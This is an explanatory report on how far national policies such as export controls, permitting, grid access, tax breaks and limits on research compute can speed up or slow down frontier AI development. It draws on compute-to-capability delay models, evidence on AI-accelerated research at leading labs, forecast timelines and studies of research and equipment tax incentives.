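# How much national policy can speed up or slow down frontier AI development

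## What sets the pace of frontier AI and where governments can act

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work. Governments influence it through subsidies, taxes, permits, energy policy, export controls and, occasionally, direct orders. Researchers disagree about how much one government acting alone can speed it up or slow it down. The effect is hard to estimate partly because a policy may change where an industry builds without changing how fast it builds worldwide. Extra building matters for AI only to the extent that it brings more capable systems sooner.

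### From chips to capability

An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power (compute). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data as the raw material and compute as the engine that processes it, with algorithms determining which operations the engine performs. Skilled people produce and combine all three.

A company first buys or rents AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), packed into servers. It houses the servers in data centers, which need cooling, networking and a lot of electricity. The industry therefore measures data centers by the power they draw. A large one draws 100 megawatts, and the biggest clusters draw a gigawatt or more. A gigawatt is about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Training, in which a system learns from vast amounts of data, is the most compute-intensive part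 of development. The company also uses compute to refine the trained system, do experiments and run finished systems for customers.

The experiments matter because they lead to better methods. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that gives more capability from the same compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the standard example. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors worked with about as much data and compute as others already had. Better systems bring in customers, whose revenue pays for more chips, and help the company's researchers build the next generation.

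Most government levers act on the compute in this chain. Officials can find a large data center, count its chips and block a shipment, and a few companies dominate key steps of chip production. Data, methods and trained systems are easy to copy, so they are much harder for governments to control. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-hungry branch of AI, tilts their analysis towards the importance of compute. They also list progress in algorithms and hardware among the things that limit compute controls. A 10% cut in compute would therefore not necessarily slow frontier development by 10%, and several groups have built models to estimate how many months of delay a change in compute would cause.

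### How much companies spend

Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) expected to spend as much as $828 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That total covers their operations worldwide. It is an imperfect measure of the AI build-out because it leaves out other companies and includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

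US data center construction ran at an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9% from a year earlier, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). That figure covers buildings but not the servers inside them. The research firm Gartner forecast $2.4 trillion of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure in 2027, 53% more than in 2026, which implies roughly $1.6 trillion for 2026. Other estimates of the 2026 world total are nearer $1 trillion, so much depends on what each estimate includes.

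A government that offers cheap land or construction labor affects only about a fifth of the capital cost of a current AI data center. IT equipment makes up the other 80%, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and chips cost about the same everywhere.

### The levers and their delays

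The table sets each lever beside the step it touches. The times are rough and run from the government's decision to the first effect.

| Lever | Step it touches | Rough time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for chip factories | Supply of chips | Four years or more |
| Tax rules | Cost of chips, buildings and research | The same tax year for a company's bill; about two years for a new data center |
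| Permits | Data center sites and on-site power | About two years from approval to first operation in the United States |
| Grid access | Electricity | Three to five years where the grid is congested |
| Export controls | Which countries can buy chips | Weeks for a rule; longer for a country's total compute |
| Direct orders and limits | Training of new systems, or access to finished ones | Days for an order to one company; far longer for a new law |

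Of the inputs to frontier AI, chip factories take the longest to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. A subsidy passed today is unlikely to add chips before about 2030 unless it speeds up a factory already under way.

Data centers are faster to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that they take 24 months from project approval to first operation in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. These are roughly median figures, drawn from completed and announced projects, and individual sites vary widely. OpenAI switched on the first phase of its data center in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. The estimates count only the time after a project has its main permits and has settled how it will get power. Eliminating the permitting stage would therefore still leave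 about two years of construction and connection, then roughly another year before a 100-megawatt site reached full capacity.

Restrictions on permits also take time to have an effect. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 24 gigawatts of capacity due in 2027 at just 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction. Most of that capacity was more than half finished. A halt to new approvals this winter would barely affect those sites. A construction economist quoted by Peck also expects already approved projects to sustain spending for "the next few quarters".

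Getting electricity to a data center often takes longer than constructing the building. Projects must wait in an interconnection queue for permission to connect to the grid. In the United States, new power sources took an average of five years to connect in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007, according to *The Compute Coalition*. Data centers wait around three years for a connection in Scotland and can wait five or more in the rest of the United Kingdom. Large transformers, which raise and lower grid voltages, now take more than two years to arrive in North America. Many developers avoid the queue by generating power on site, known as behind-the-meter power, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this a partial solution at best.

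In their financial model of a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay costs the owner $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million. Losing bonus depreciation, the right to deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years, costs only $61 million. By these estimates, a government that wants to attract data centers does better to shorten delays than to cut taxes. The model relies mostly on public data, its builders call their conclusions tentative, and a 100-megawatt site is no longer large enough to train frontier models. Because the model estimates a project's value to its owner, it is good evidence of where a company will prefer to build but much weaker evidence of how much the industry will build in total. Demand probably matters more for the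 total. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data center's value, more than removing any of the tax breaks takes away.

Export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of goods or technology to other countries, can change much faster. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips through an interim final rule, which skips the usual public comment beforehand, as Dille reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026). Such a rule can stop the next shipment, but chips already delivered keep working, so the effect on a country's total compute grows only as its rivals add newer chips and its own stock ages.

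The fastest way for a government to act is to order a single company to do something. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). By Saturday the company had said it would disable both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The government gave no specific details of its security concern, according to Reuters (*US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*, 2026). The episode is good evidence that a government can act quickly this way, but poor evidence about the pace of development, because the reported order covered the use of finished models and not the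 training of new ones. Shutting foreign employees out of the company's best models may have slowed some research as a side effect.

### Binding constraints

A lever may work exactly as its designers intended and still change nothing, if it relieves a shortage that was not holding the industry back. Suppose that in some year manufacturers deliver enough AI chips to fill 10 gigawatts of data centers, while builders finish powered sites for 12. The compute that comes online is the smaller of the two:

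compute added = min(chips, sites) = min(10, 12) = 10 gigawatts

Suppose there are enough sites for 12 gigawatts of computing capacity but only enough chips for 10. Adding 1 gigawatt of sites leaves the total built at 10, while adding 1 gigawatt of chips raises it to 11. Chips are the binding constraint, meaning the input in shortest supply, so changes in their supply change the total. Restrictions work the same way. A freeze that stops 1 gigawatt of sites doesn't change the total, because 11 gigawatts of sites remain for 10 of chips. A freeze that stops 3 gigawatts leaves sites for only 9, which reduces the total by 1 gigawatt.

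In real markets, scarce inputs rise in price, which draws out more supply, and chips and sites are not always available in the same place at the same time. A company can also face a different limit from the rest of its industry, as Microsoft did when sites became its constraint. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capital spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other firms were late in delivering data center capacity it had arranged to use.

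The scarcest input changes over time, so the effect of a slow policy depends on what is scarce when it takes hold. SemiAnalysis forecast that the world would add more than 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, and that memory and logic chips might replace data centers and power as the main shortage in 2027 or 2028. If that is right, a permitting reform passed at the end of 2026 would deliver its first new sites around the end of 2028, when chips would be scarcer than sites. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, and the investor Brad Gerstner guessed that only about 25 gigawatts would be built. If he is right, sites and power would probably stay scarce for longer, and the same reform would have a much larger effect.

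### What a policy adds

Suppose a company builds a 500-megawatt data center in a state that offers a tax break, and the governor announces 500 megawatts of new investment. Without the tax break, the company would have built the same data center on the same schedule at a site it already had in the next state.

Suppose a tax break draws a 500-megawatt data center to a region. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the policy, in this case 500 megawatts next door. Additionality is investment that nobody would have made anywhere without the policy, and here it is zero. Relocation is investment that a policy moves from one place to another without changing the total, and here it is all 500 megawatts. Mixed cases are more common. If the company would have built only 400 megawatts next door, the tax break relocated 400 and added 100.

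How much a policy adds depends on whether one measures national or world capacity. If a 500-megawatt data center would otherwise have been built in another country, the national government can fairly report a gain of 500 megawatts, but the world total has not changed. It also depends on whether one counts buildings or compute. If chip supply is the limit, even a data center that nobody would otherwise have built adds no compute to the world, because its chips would have gone into another one. A policy may also change only the timing, so that a data center opens six months sooner than it would have.

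Phillips-Robins and colleagues openly favor relocation, writing that democracies need a shift in relative progress, not a faster build-out overall. Their ranking of ten countries fits that aim, with a one-year delay dropping the United States from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. The ranking does not show that a delay in Texas reduces the world's compute by a corresponding amount.

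Nobody can observe what would have happened without a policy, so researchers have to estimate it. One of their main methods is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to the policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose a state with a new tax break goes from 100 megawatts of data centers to 180, while a neighboring state without one goes from 90 to 140. The first grew by 80 megawatts and the second by 50, so the estimated effect is 30 megawatts. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that increased growth equally in both states, such as rising demand for AI. The estimate is right only if both states would have grown by the same amount without the tax break, which researchers check against earlier years but cannot prove.

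The method overstates a policy's effect when projects relocate from the comparison state. Suppose both states would have grown by 65 megawatts without the tax break, which pulled 15 across the border. The first state then grows by 80 and the neighbor by 50, as before, and the estimate is again 30. The true gain is 15 for the first state and zero for the two together. The comparison counts the same 15 megawatts twice, once as the first state's gain and once as the neighbor's loss. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing comparison states too far away to compete for the same projects, or by measuring total growth across whole regions. A policy that covers an entire country leaves no untreated state, so researchers have to compare that country with others, which differ in many ways besides the policy.

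## Models that turn a change in computing power into months of delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a small model that converts an estimate of how much compute a policy adds or removes into an estimate of how much sooner or later more capable AI arrives. The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled person needs. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks and found that the 50% horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

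### How the model works

The model starts from effective compute, which is the compute a company uses for training (C) multiplied by the quality of its methods (A). If better methods let a company train an equally good system with half the compute, A has doubled. The time horizon Y depends on nothing but this product:

Y = F(A × C)

Methods improve through research, and in the model research runs on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how ideas accumulate:

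rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Because of β, a company that ran the same number of experiments every year would see its percentage gains shrink towards zero, so steady algorithmic progress needs ever more experiments. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

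Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training compute and experimental compute grow in step. That gives their main result:

growth rate of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

In this model, e is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute when methods stay the same. If compute growth halves, the time horizon's growth rate halves too. A shortage of compute slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

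Their estimate of e (about 0.45) and an estimate of λ/β for OpenAI (about 0.95) give a multiplier of roughly 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, this multiplier implies that time horizons should double about every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR observed.

### The test and the forecast

The proportional result holds only if e stays constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each comes in several sizes built with roughly the same methods but different amounts of compute. They plotted time horizon against training compute for 30 data points, using logarithmic scales for both. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect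 fit).

The trend flattened somewhat at the top. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest models used their compute inefficiently. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit is good, but it comes from only two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama's directly, with less care than METR normally takes, and they don't call the result decisive. The fit also tests only the first link in the model, from training compute to capability. It doesn't test the more disputed assumption that experiments, rather than researchers, limit the improvement of methods.

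Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. The forecast has models completing one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the years of slower growth. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening may indicate, the delays get much longer, with one-week tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

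Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative, and events since have weakened both of its inputs. *METR Time Horizons*, METR's January 2026 post on its revised measurements, estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In April the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At that pace the simple trend would reach one-month tasks around the end of 2027 or in 2028, instead of 2029.

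The spending plans are also more than a year old. Revenue pays for much of a company's compute. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Companies growing that fast can probably afford more compute after 2028 than OpenAI planned for in 2025, if chips and power are available.

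The model is derived from the observation that horizons and compute both grow at constant rates, so the faster growth in horizons is a problem for it. A change in how companies train their systems may explain part of the speedup. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improve about two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of four measures and no faster on the fourth. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizable fraction of their compute for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind such models, and can no longer raise that fraction quickly.

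### A rule of thumb

The model yields a simple formula for the delay that a one-off loss of compute causes. Suppose compute grows at a continuous rate g, and a policy permanently removes a share s of it without changing the growth rate afterwards. Compute is then (1−s) times what it would have been. It regains any given level after a delay d, when growth has made up the loss:

(1−s) × e^(g × d) = 1, so d = −ln(1−s) / g

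In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The ratio λ/β cancels out because, in the long run, a loss of compute reduces algorithmic progress and training in the same proportions as growth restores them.

If compute doubles every six months, its growth rate g is about 0.116 a month. Losing 10% of compute then delays progress by about 0.9 months, and losing half delays it by one doubling period, or six months. The six-month figure comes from the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, cited by Whitfill and colleagues, that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Fivefold growth means a doubling every 5.2 months.

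The industry as a whole may be growing more slowly than that. Gartner forecasts that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure will rise 53% in 2027. If each dollar also buys a third more computing than the year before, the compute that the industry buys will only double that year. Frontier companies can outpace the industry only for a while, by putting a growing share of the world's chips into research and training.

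| Share of compute lost | Delay if compute grows 5x a year | Delay if compute grows 4x a year | Delay if compute grows 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 25% | 2.1 months | 2.5 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 5.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 10.3 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The delay is smaller at first because a company that loses compute keeps the methods it has already discovered, and only its training runs shrink immediately. With λ/β at 0.95, a 10% loss initially sets progress back by about half a month. The setback grows to 0.9 months as the company runs fewer experiments and discovers fewer new methods. Whitfill and colleagues' equations suggest this growth takes some months.

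A policy that lowers the growth rate of compute delays progress more the longer it lasts. If a tax reduces that rate by a tenth, it delays a milestone that was three years away by four months and one that was six years away by eight months. A one-off loss of a tenth of compute delays either milestone by 0.9 months.

The formula's input is the share of research and training compute that the leading companies lose, which can differ from the share lost nationally. A company that loses a tenth of its chips can absorb the whole loss by using fewer chips to serve customers, leaving research untouched. The formula also treats the loss as permanent, so it overstates the effect of a rule that only postpones data centers. It leaves out compute overhang, the compute that accumulates during a pause and allows faster progress afterward.

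### Whether compute or research labor limits progress

Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of their equation for algorithmic progress, partly for simplicity. They say their model holds only while compute is the bottleneck. The model rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more compute.

An appendix adds human labor to the model, using estimates in which labor accounts for about two-thirds of research input and compute for one-third. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% found without labor. But this calculation covers only human labor, and AI systems that do research can add labor far faster than any company can hire.

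METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

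The public evidence gives only limited support for those conclusions. On Anthropic's internal version of a standard capability index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the 80%, the number that matters most for the Whitfill model.

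In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much research labor such a doubling would take. Capability depends on both methods and training compute, so if only methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Methods in turn depend on labor and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas faster, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold today. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold. Cotra says the estimate is rough, and it relies on assumed weights. If it is about right, a tenfold increase in labor has only doubled the pace, so compute still holds progress back a great deal.

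*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that research compute accounts for part of the acceleration METR credits to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment they run becomes more valuable, so it makes sense for a company to give them more compute for experiments too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments also use compute. Tadepalli weights labor at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45. If Anthropic scaled both up together, AI would get 55% of the credit METR gives it, or 44% of the total acceleration. This assumes Anthropic could get more research compute without paying steeply more for each extra chip. If chips were scarce, it would have added fewer, and AI's share would be larger.

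Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported that the company credited the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. The Whitfill model would predict these results.

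Within seven weeks after that report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but both could be accurate if the speed-up is recent, or if AI's help has so far kept progress on trend while ideas got harder to find.

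Given the evidence from Anthropic, the compute-only version of the model is probably wrong for at least one leading company. Whitfill and colleagues' appendix shows how much the estimates change when research labor is included. If compute grows fourfold a year and research labor, including AI labor, grows tenfold, halving compute growth slows progress by about 28%. A one-off loss of half the compute delays progress by a little over three months, compared with six in the compute-only version, and a 10% loss delays it by about two weeks. These figures probably understate the delay, since a company that loses chips also loses some of the AI labor that runs on them.

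### Which policies lose force

If AI does most of the research, policies that change the number of human researchers lose the most influence. A research tax credit that helps a company hire 5% more people, or a visa rule that leaves it with 5% fewer, changes a shrinking part of its research labor. Policies on new chips and new sites also have less effect per unit of compute, because companies get more of their progress from the compute they already have. Both kinds of policy still have some effect, and AI labor makes every extra chip more valuable to the company that owns it. But a government trying to slow development could stop every new data center and still see fast progress for some time.

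Limits on how companies use their existing compute lose less of their effect. Tadepalli concludes that a large role for research compute is a reason to restrict it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log and disclose what they use their compute for, so that a limit on the share going to capabilities research can be checked. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. This cuts research compute by about 70%. By the rule of thumb, the resulting delay is a little over ten months if compute doubles every six months, and somewhat under six months with the tenfold labor growth described above. The limit requires no change in the total number of chips, but companies would have a strong incentive to relabel research as something else.

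A waiting period limits AI labor directly. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. A 60-day wait would delay each successive model by less than 60 days, because researchers would keep working with the older model. The length of the delay depends on how much better the new model is at research.

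### How soon the milestones may come

The value of a slow policy depends on how much time is left before the systems it is meant to affect arrive. Forecasts of their arrival have moved much earlier in a few months. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November everyone in the group thought it would likely arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial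 deliberate slowdown, so they can serve as a baseline for judging a policy.

METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI alone now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, and half of those reached the milestone by February 2027. Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending the trend in the speed-up reported by staff gave mid-2028.

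These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them use data from one company. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors. It also argues for a pause in frontier development, and its forecasts moved by more than a year in the first months of 2026. Others were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

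Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. A forecast of when AI will be able to do one-month tasks, such as Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of 2033, is therefore hard to compare with a forecast of when AI will be a superhuman researcher.

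Even so, most policies take effect slowly compared with the forecast timelines. A chip factory subsidy or permitting reform passed now is unlikely to add compute before about the end of 2028. If there is an even chance that AI outperforms top experts before 2028, there is at most an even chance that such a policy affects when that happens. It could still affect how many such systems a country can run afterwards.

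Suppose a policy needs five years to take effect and then cuts compute growth by a quarter. If a milestone would otherwise arrive in two years, the policy does not delay it. If the milestone is nine years away, the last four years stretch to five years and four months, a delay of 16 months. A limit that halves research compute within weeks delays the milestone by up to six months in either case. If the two dates are equally likely, the slow policy produces a longer average delay, eight months against at most six, but all of that delay comes in the case where the government already had nine years to prepare.

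## Studies of tax breaks for research, equipment and data centers

Economists have measured the effects of tax changes better than those of most other policies, because tax rules often treat similar companies differently. A rule may favor firms below a certain size, or start on a date that falls inside one firm's accounting year and outside another's. These differences create natural experiments, in which economists can compare similar firms that the rule treats differently. The best of these studies cover firms that are nearly all much smaller than a frontier AI developer, so their relevance depends on whether large and small firms respond alike.

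### Research relief in Britain

Since the early 2000s, Britain has let companies deduct more from their taxable profits than they spend on research, with a higher rate for smaller companies. In August 2008 the government doubled the size limit for the higher rate, from €43 million of total assets to €86 million. Companies below the new limit could deduct an extra 75% of their research costs and claim cash if they made a loss, while larger companies could deduct an extra 30%.

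*Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) compared 5,744 firms with assets between €61 million and €111 million in 2007. It used regression discontinuity, which assumes that a firm with €85 million of assets is much like one with €87 million, on the other side of the asset limit for the tax relief. If research jumps exactly at that limit, the tax relief is the most likely cause.

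After the change, firms just below the limit each filed about 0.05 more patents a year than firms just above it, a rise of about 76% on the earlier average of 0.066. They also spent £63,387 a year more on research, against an earlier average of £73,977. The gap opened only after 2008. The extra patents were as good as the rest on quality measures such as later citations. Firms working on closely related technology also patented more, but only in fields with fewer than about 200 firms.

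Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that a 1% fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 4%, where most studies find 1% to 2%. They think the response was larger because firms were short of cash. The tax relief raised patenting only in industries where firms hold little cash relative to their capital, and it arrived during the financial crisis, when credit was scarce. The researchers warn against applying the result to firms of all sizes, and they assumed a response of 1.4% when estimating the scheme's effect on large companies.

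The average firm in the sample spent about as much on research as it costs to employ one or two engineers. Such a firm may lack the money for a good project, unlike a developer that can raise billions of dollars for chips.

### The American rule that delayed research deductions

A US tax change in 2022 pushed toward slower AI development. Companies had long deducted research costs in full in the year they incurred them. The change required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over six tax years, with 10% in the first, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the sixth. Congress had included the change in its 2017 tax law to offset the cost of other provisions, and many companies expected Congress to repeal it before it took effect.

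The rule hit fast-growing, research-heavy companies hardest. Suppose a company takes in $4 billion and spends $5 billion on research, losing $1 billion. Under the old rule it would owe no tax. Under the new one it could deduct only $500 million of the research spending in the first year, leaving a taxable profit of $3.5 billion. It would owe 21% of that, or $735 million, unless it had past losses or credits to reduce the bill.

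*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) measured the limit's first-year effect on 1,011 US public companies. The limit applied in 2022 to companies whose accounting years ended in December, and a year later to those whose years ended in September, October or November. Relative to the second group, the December companies' cash tax rates rose by about ten percentage points. Their research spending fell by 4.5% on average, and by 11.6% in the most research-intensive third. A frontier developer that permanently cut its research and training compute by 11.6% would be delayed by about a month, according to the rule of thumb for compute that doubles every six months.

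The 11.6% estimate is weak evidence about AI. Only 93 of the 1,011 companies were in the comparison group. When Cowx and colleagues limited the companies with accounting years ending in December to those that had disclosed an effect from the rule, the average fall in research was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. The study also excludes private companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic were at the time, and companies whose accounting years end between January and August, including Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia.

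Companies with easier access to money largely kept their research going, but they bought back fewer of their own shares and spent less on buildings and equipment. Across the whole sample, capital spending fell by 18.5% of its average rate, relative to the comparison group. In most industries this response protects research, but in frontier AI it could slow research down, because capital spending includes the chips that research runs on.

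Congress restored the full deduction for domestic research in July 2025, for tax years that began in 2025 or later. Companies whose tax years end in December got it back from January, while those whose tax years end in September had to wait until October, so economists can compare the two groups again, this time as the deduction returns. The results will be harder to interpret, because the same law restored the full write-off for equipment and an AI investment boom was already under way.

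### Faster write-offs for equipment

Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, used data on more than 120,000 US firms to study how full and partial bonus depreciation affected investment. Bonus depreciation is worth much more to industries that buy long-lived equipment, which they would otherwise write off over 15 or 20 years, than to industries that buy short-lived equipment. Zwick and Mahon used that difference to separate the effect of the tax break from other influences on investment.

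*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) found that US bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct more of the cost of equipment upfront, raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to ineligible, by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. An earlier draft, *Do Financial Frictions Amplify Fiscal Policy?* (2013), put the effects at 18.5% and 31.2%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Small firms responded 95% more than big ones. Firms responded strongly when the deduction brought in cash immediately, but not when the money would come later.

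Companies write off computers over five years for tax purposes, so computers count as short-lived equipment. An AI company that mostly buys servers therefore looks more like Zwick and Mahon's comparison group than like the firms that gained most. The Tax Foundation's *Expensing Leads to More Investment and Higher Employment* reports that the top 5% of firms in Zwick and Mahon's sample made more than 60% of the new investment, so small firms' large percentage increases add less to the national total than they might appear to.

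The much broader 2017 tax law cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and let companies write off the full cost of equipment immediately. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024), a review of the law's effects, found that firms with larger tax cuts raised their investment more. It describes a loose consensus that tangible corporate investment rose by about 11%, while corporate tax revenue fell by 40%. Faster write-offs produced more investment per dollar of lost revenue than some other parts of the law. The law's schedule reduced the immediate write-off to 80% of the cost in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025, before Congress restored it in full.

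### What the write-off saves on AI chips

Suppose a US company buys $1 billion of AI chips and pays federal tax at 21%. With immediate write-off, it deducts the whole cost in the first year and saves $210 million in tax, so the chips cost $790 million after tax. Without immediate write-off, it saves the same $210 million, but later, because it deducts the cost on the tax code's five-year schedule for computers. That schedule spreads the deductions over six tax years because it assumes a purchase halfway through the first. The table uses an 8% discount rate to value each year's saving, so a dollar received a year from now is worth about 93 cents today.

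| Tax year | Share of cost deducted | Tax saved | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $42.0 million | $42.0 million |
| 2 | 32% | $67.2 million | $62.2 million |
| 3 | 19.2% | $40.3 million | $34.6 million |
| 4 | 11.52% | $24.2 million | $19.2 million |
| 5 | 11.52% | $24.2 million | $17.8 million |
| 6 | 5.76% | $12.1 million | $8.2 million |
| Total | 100% | $210 million | $184 million |

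On this schedule the chips cost $816 million after tax, which is $26 million, or 3.3%, more than with immediate write-off. The gap is $14 million at a discount rate of 4% and $36 million at 12%. At the 35% tax rate that applied before 2018, the gap would be $43 million, so the 2017 rate cut made immediate write-off less valuable.

The difference in first-year cash is much larger, at $168 million. A company that can borrow freely cares mainly about the $26 million, which is roughly what it saves in financing costs, but one that cannot borrow may be unable to buy the chips at all without the $168 million. This is probably why cash-poor firms respond so strongly to a tax break that has a small present value.

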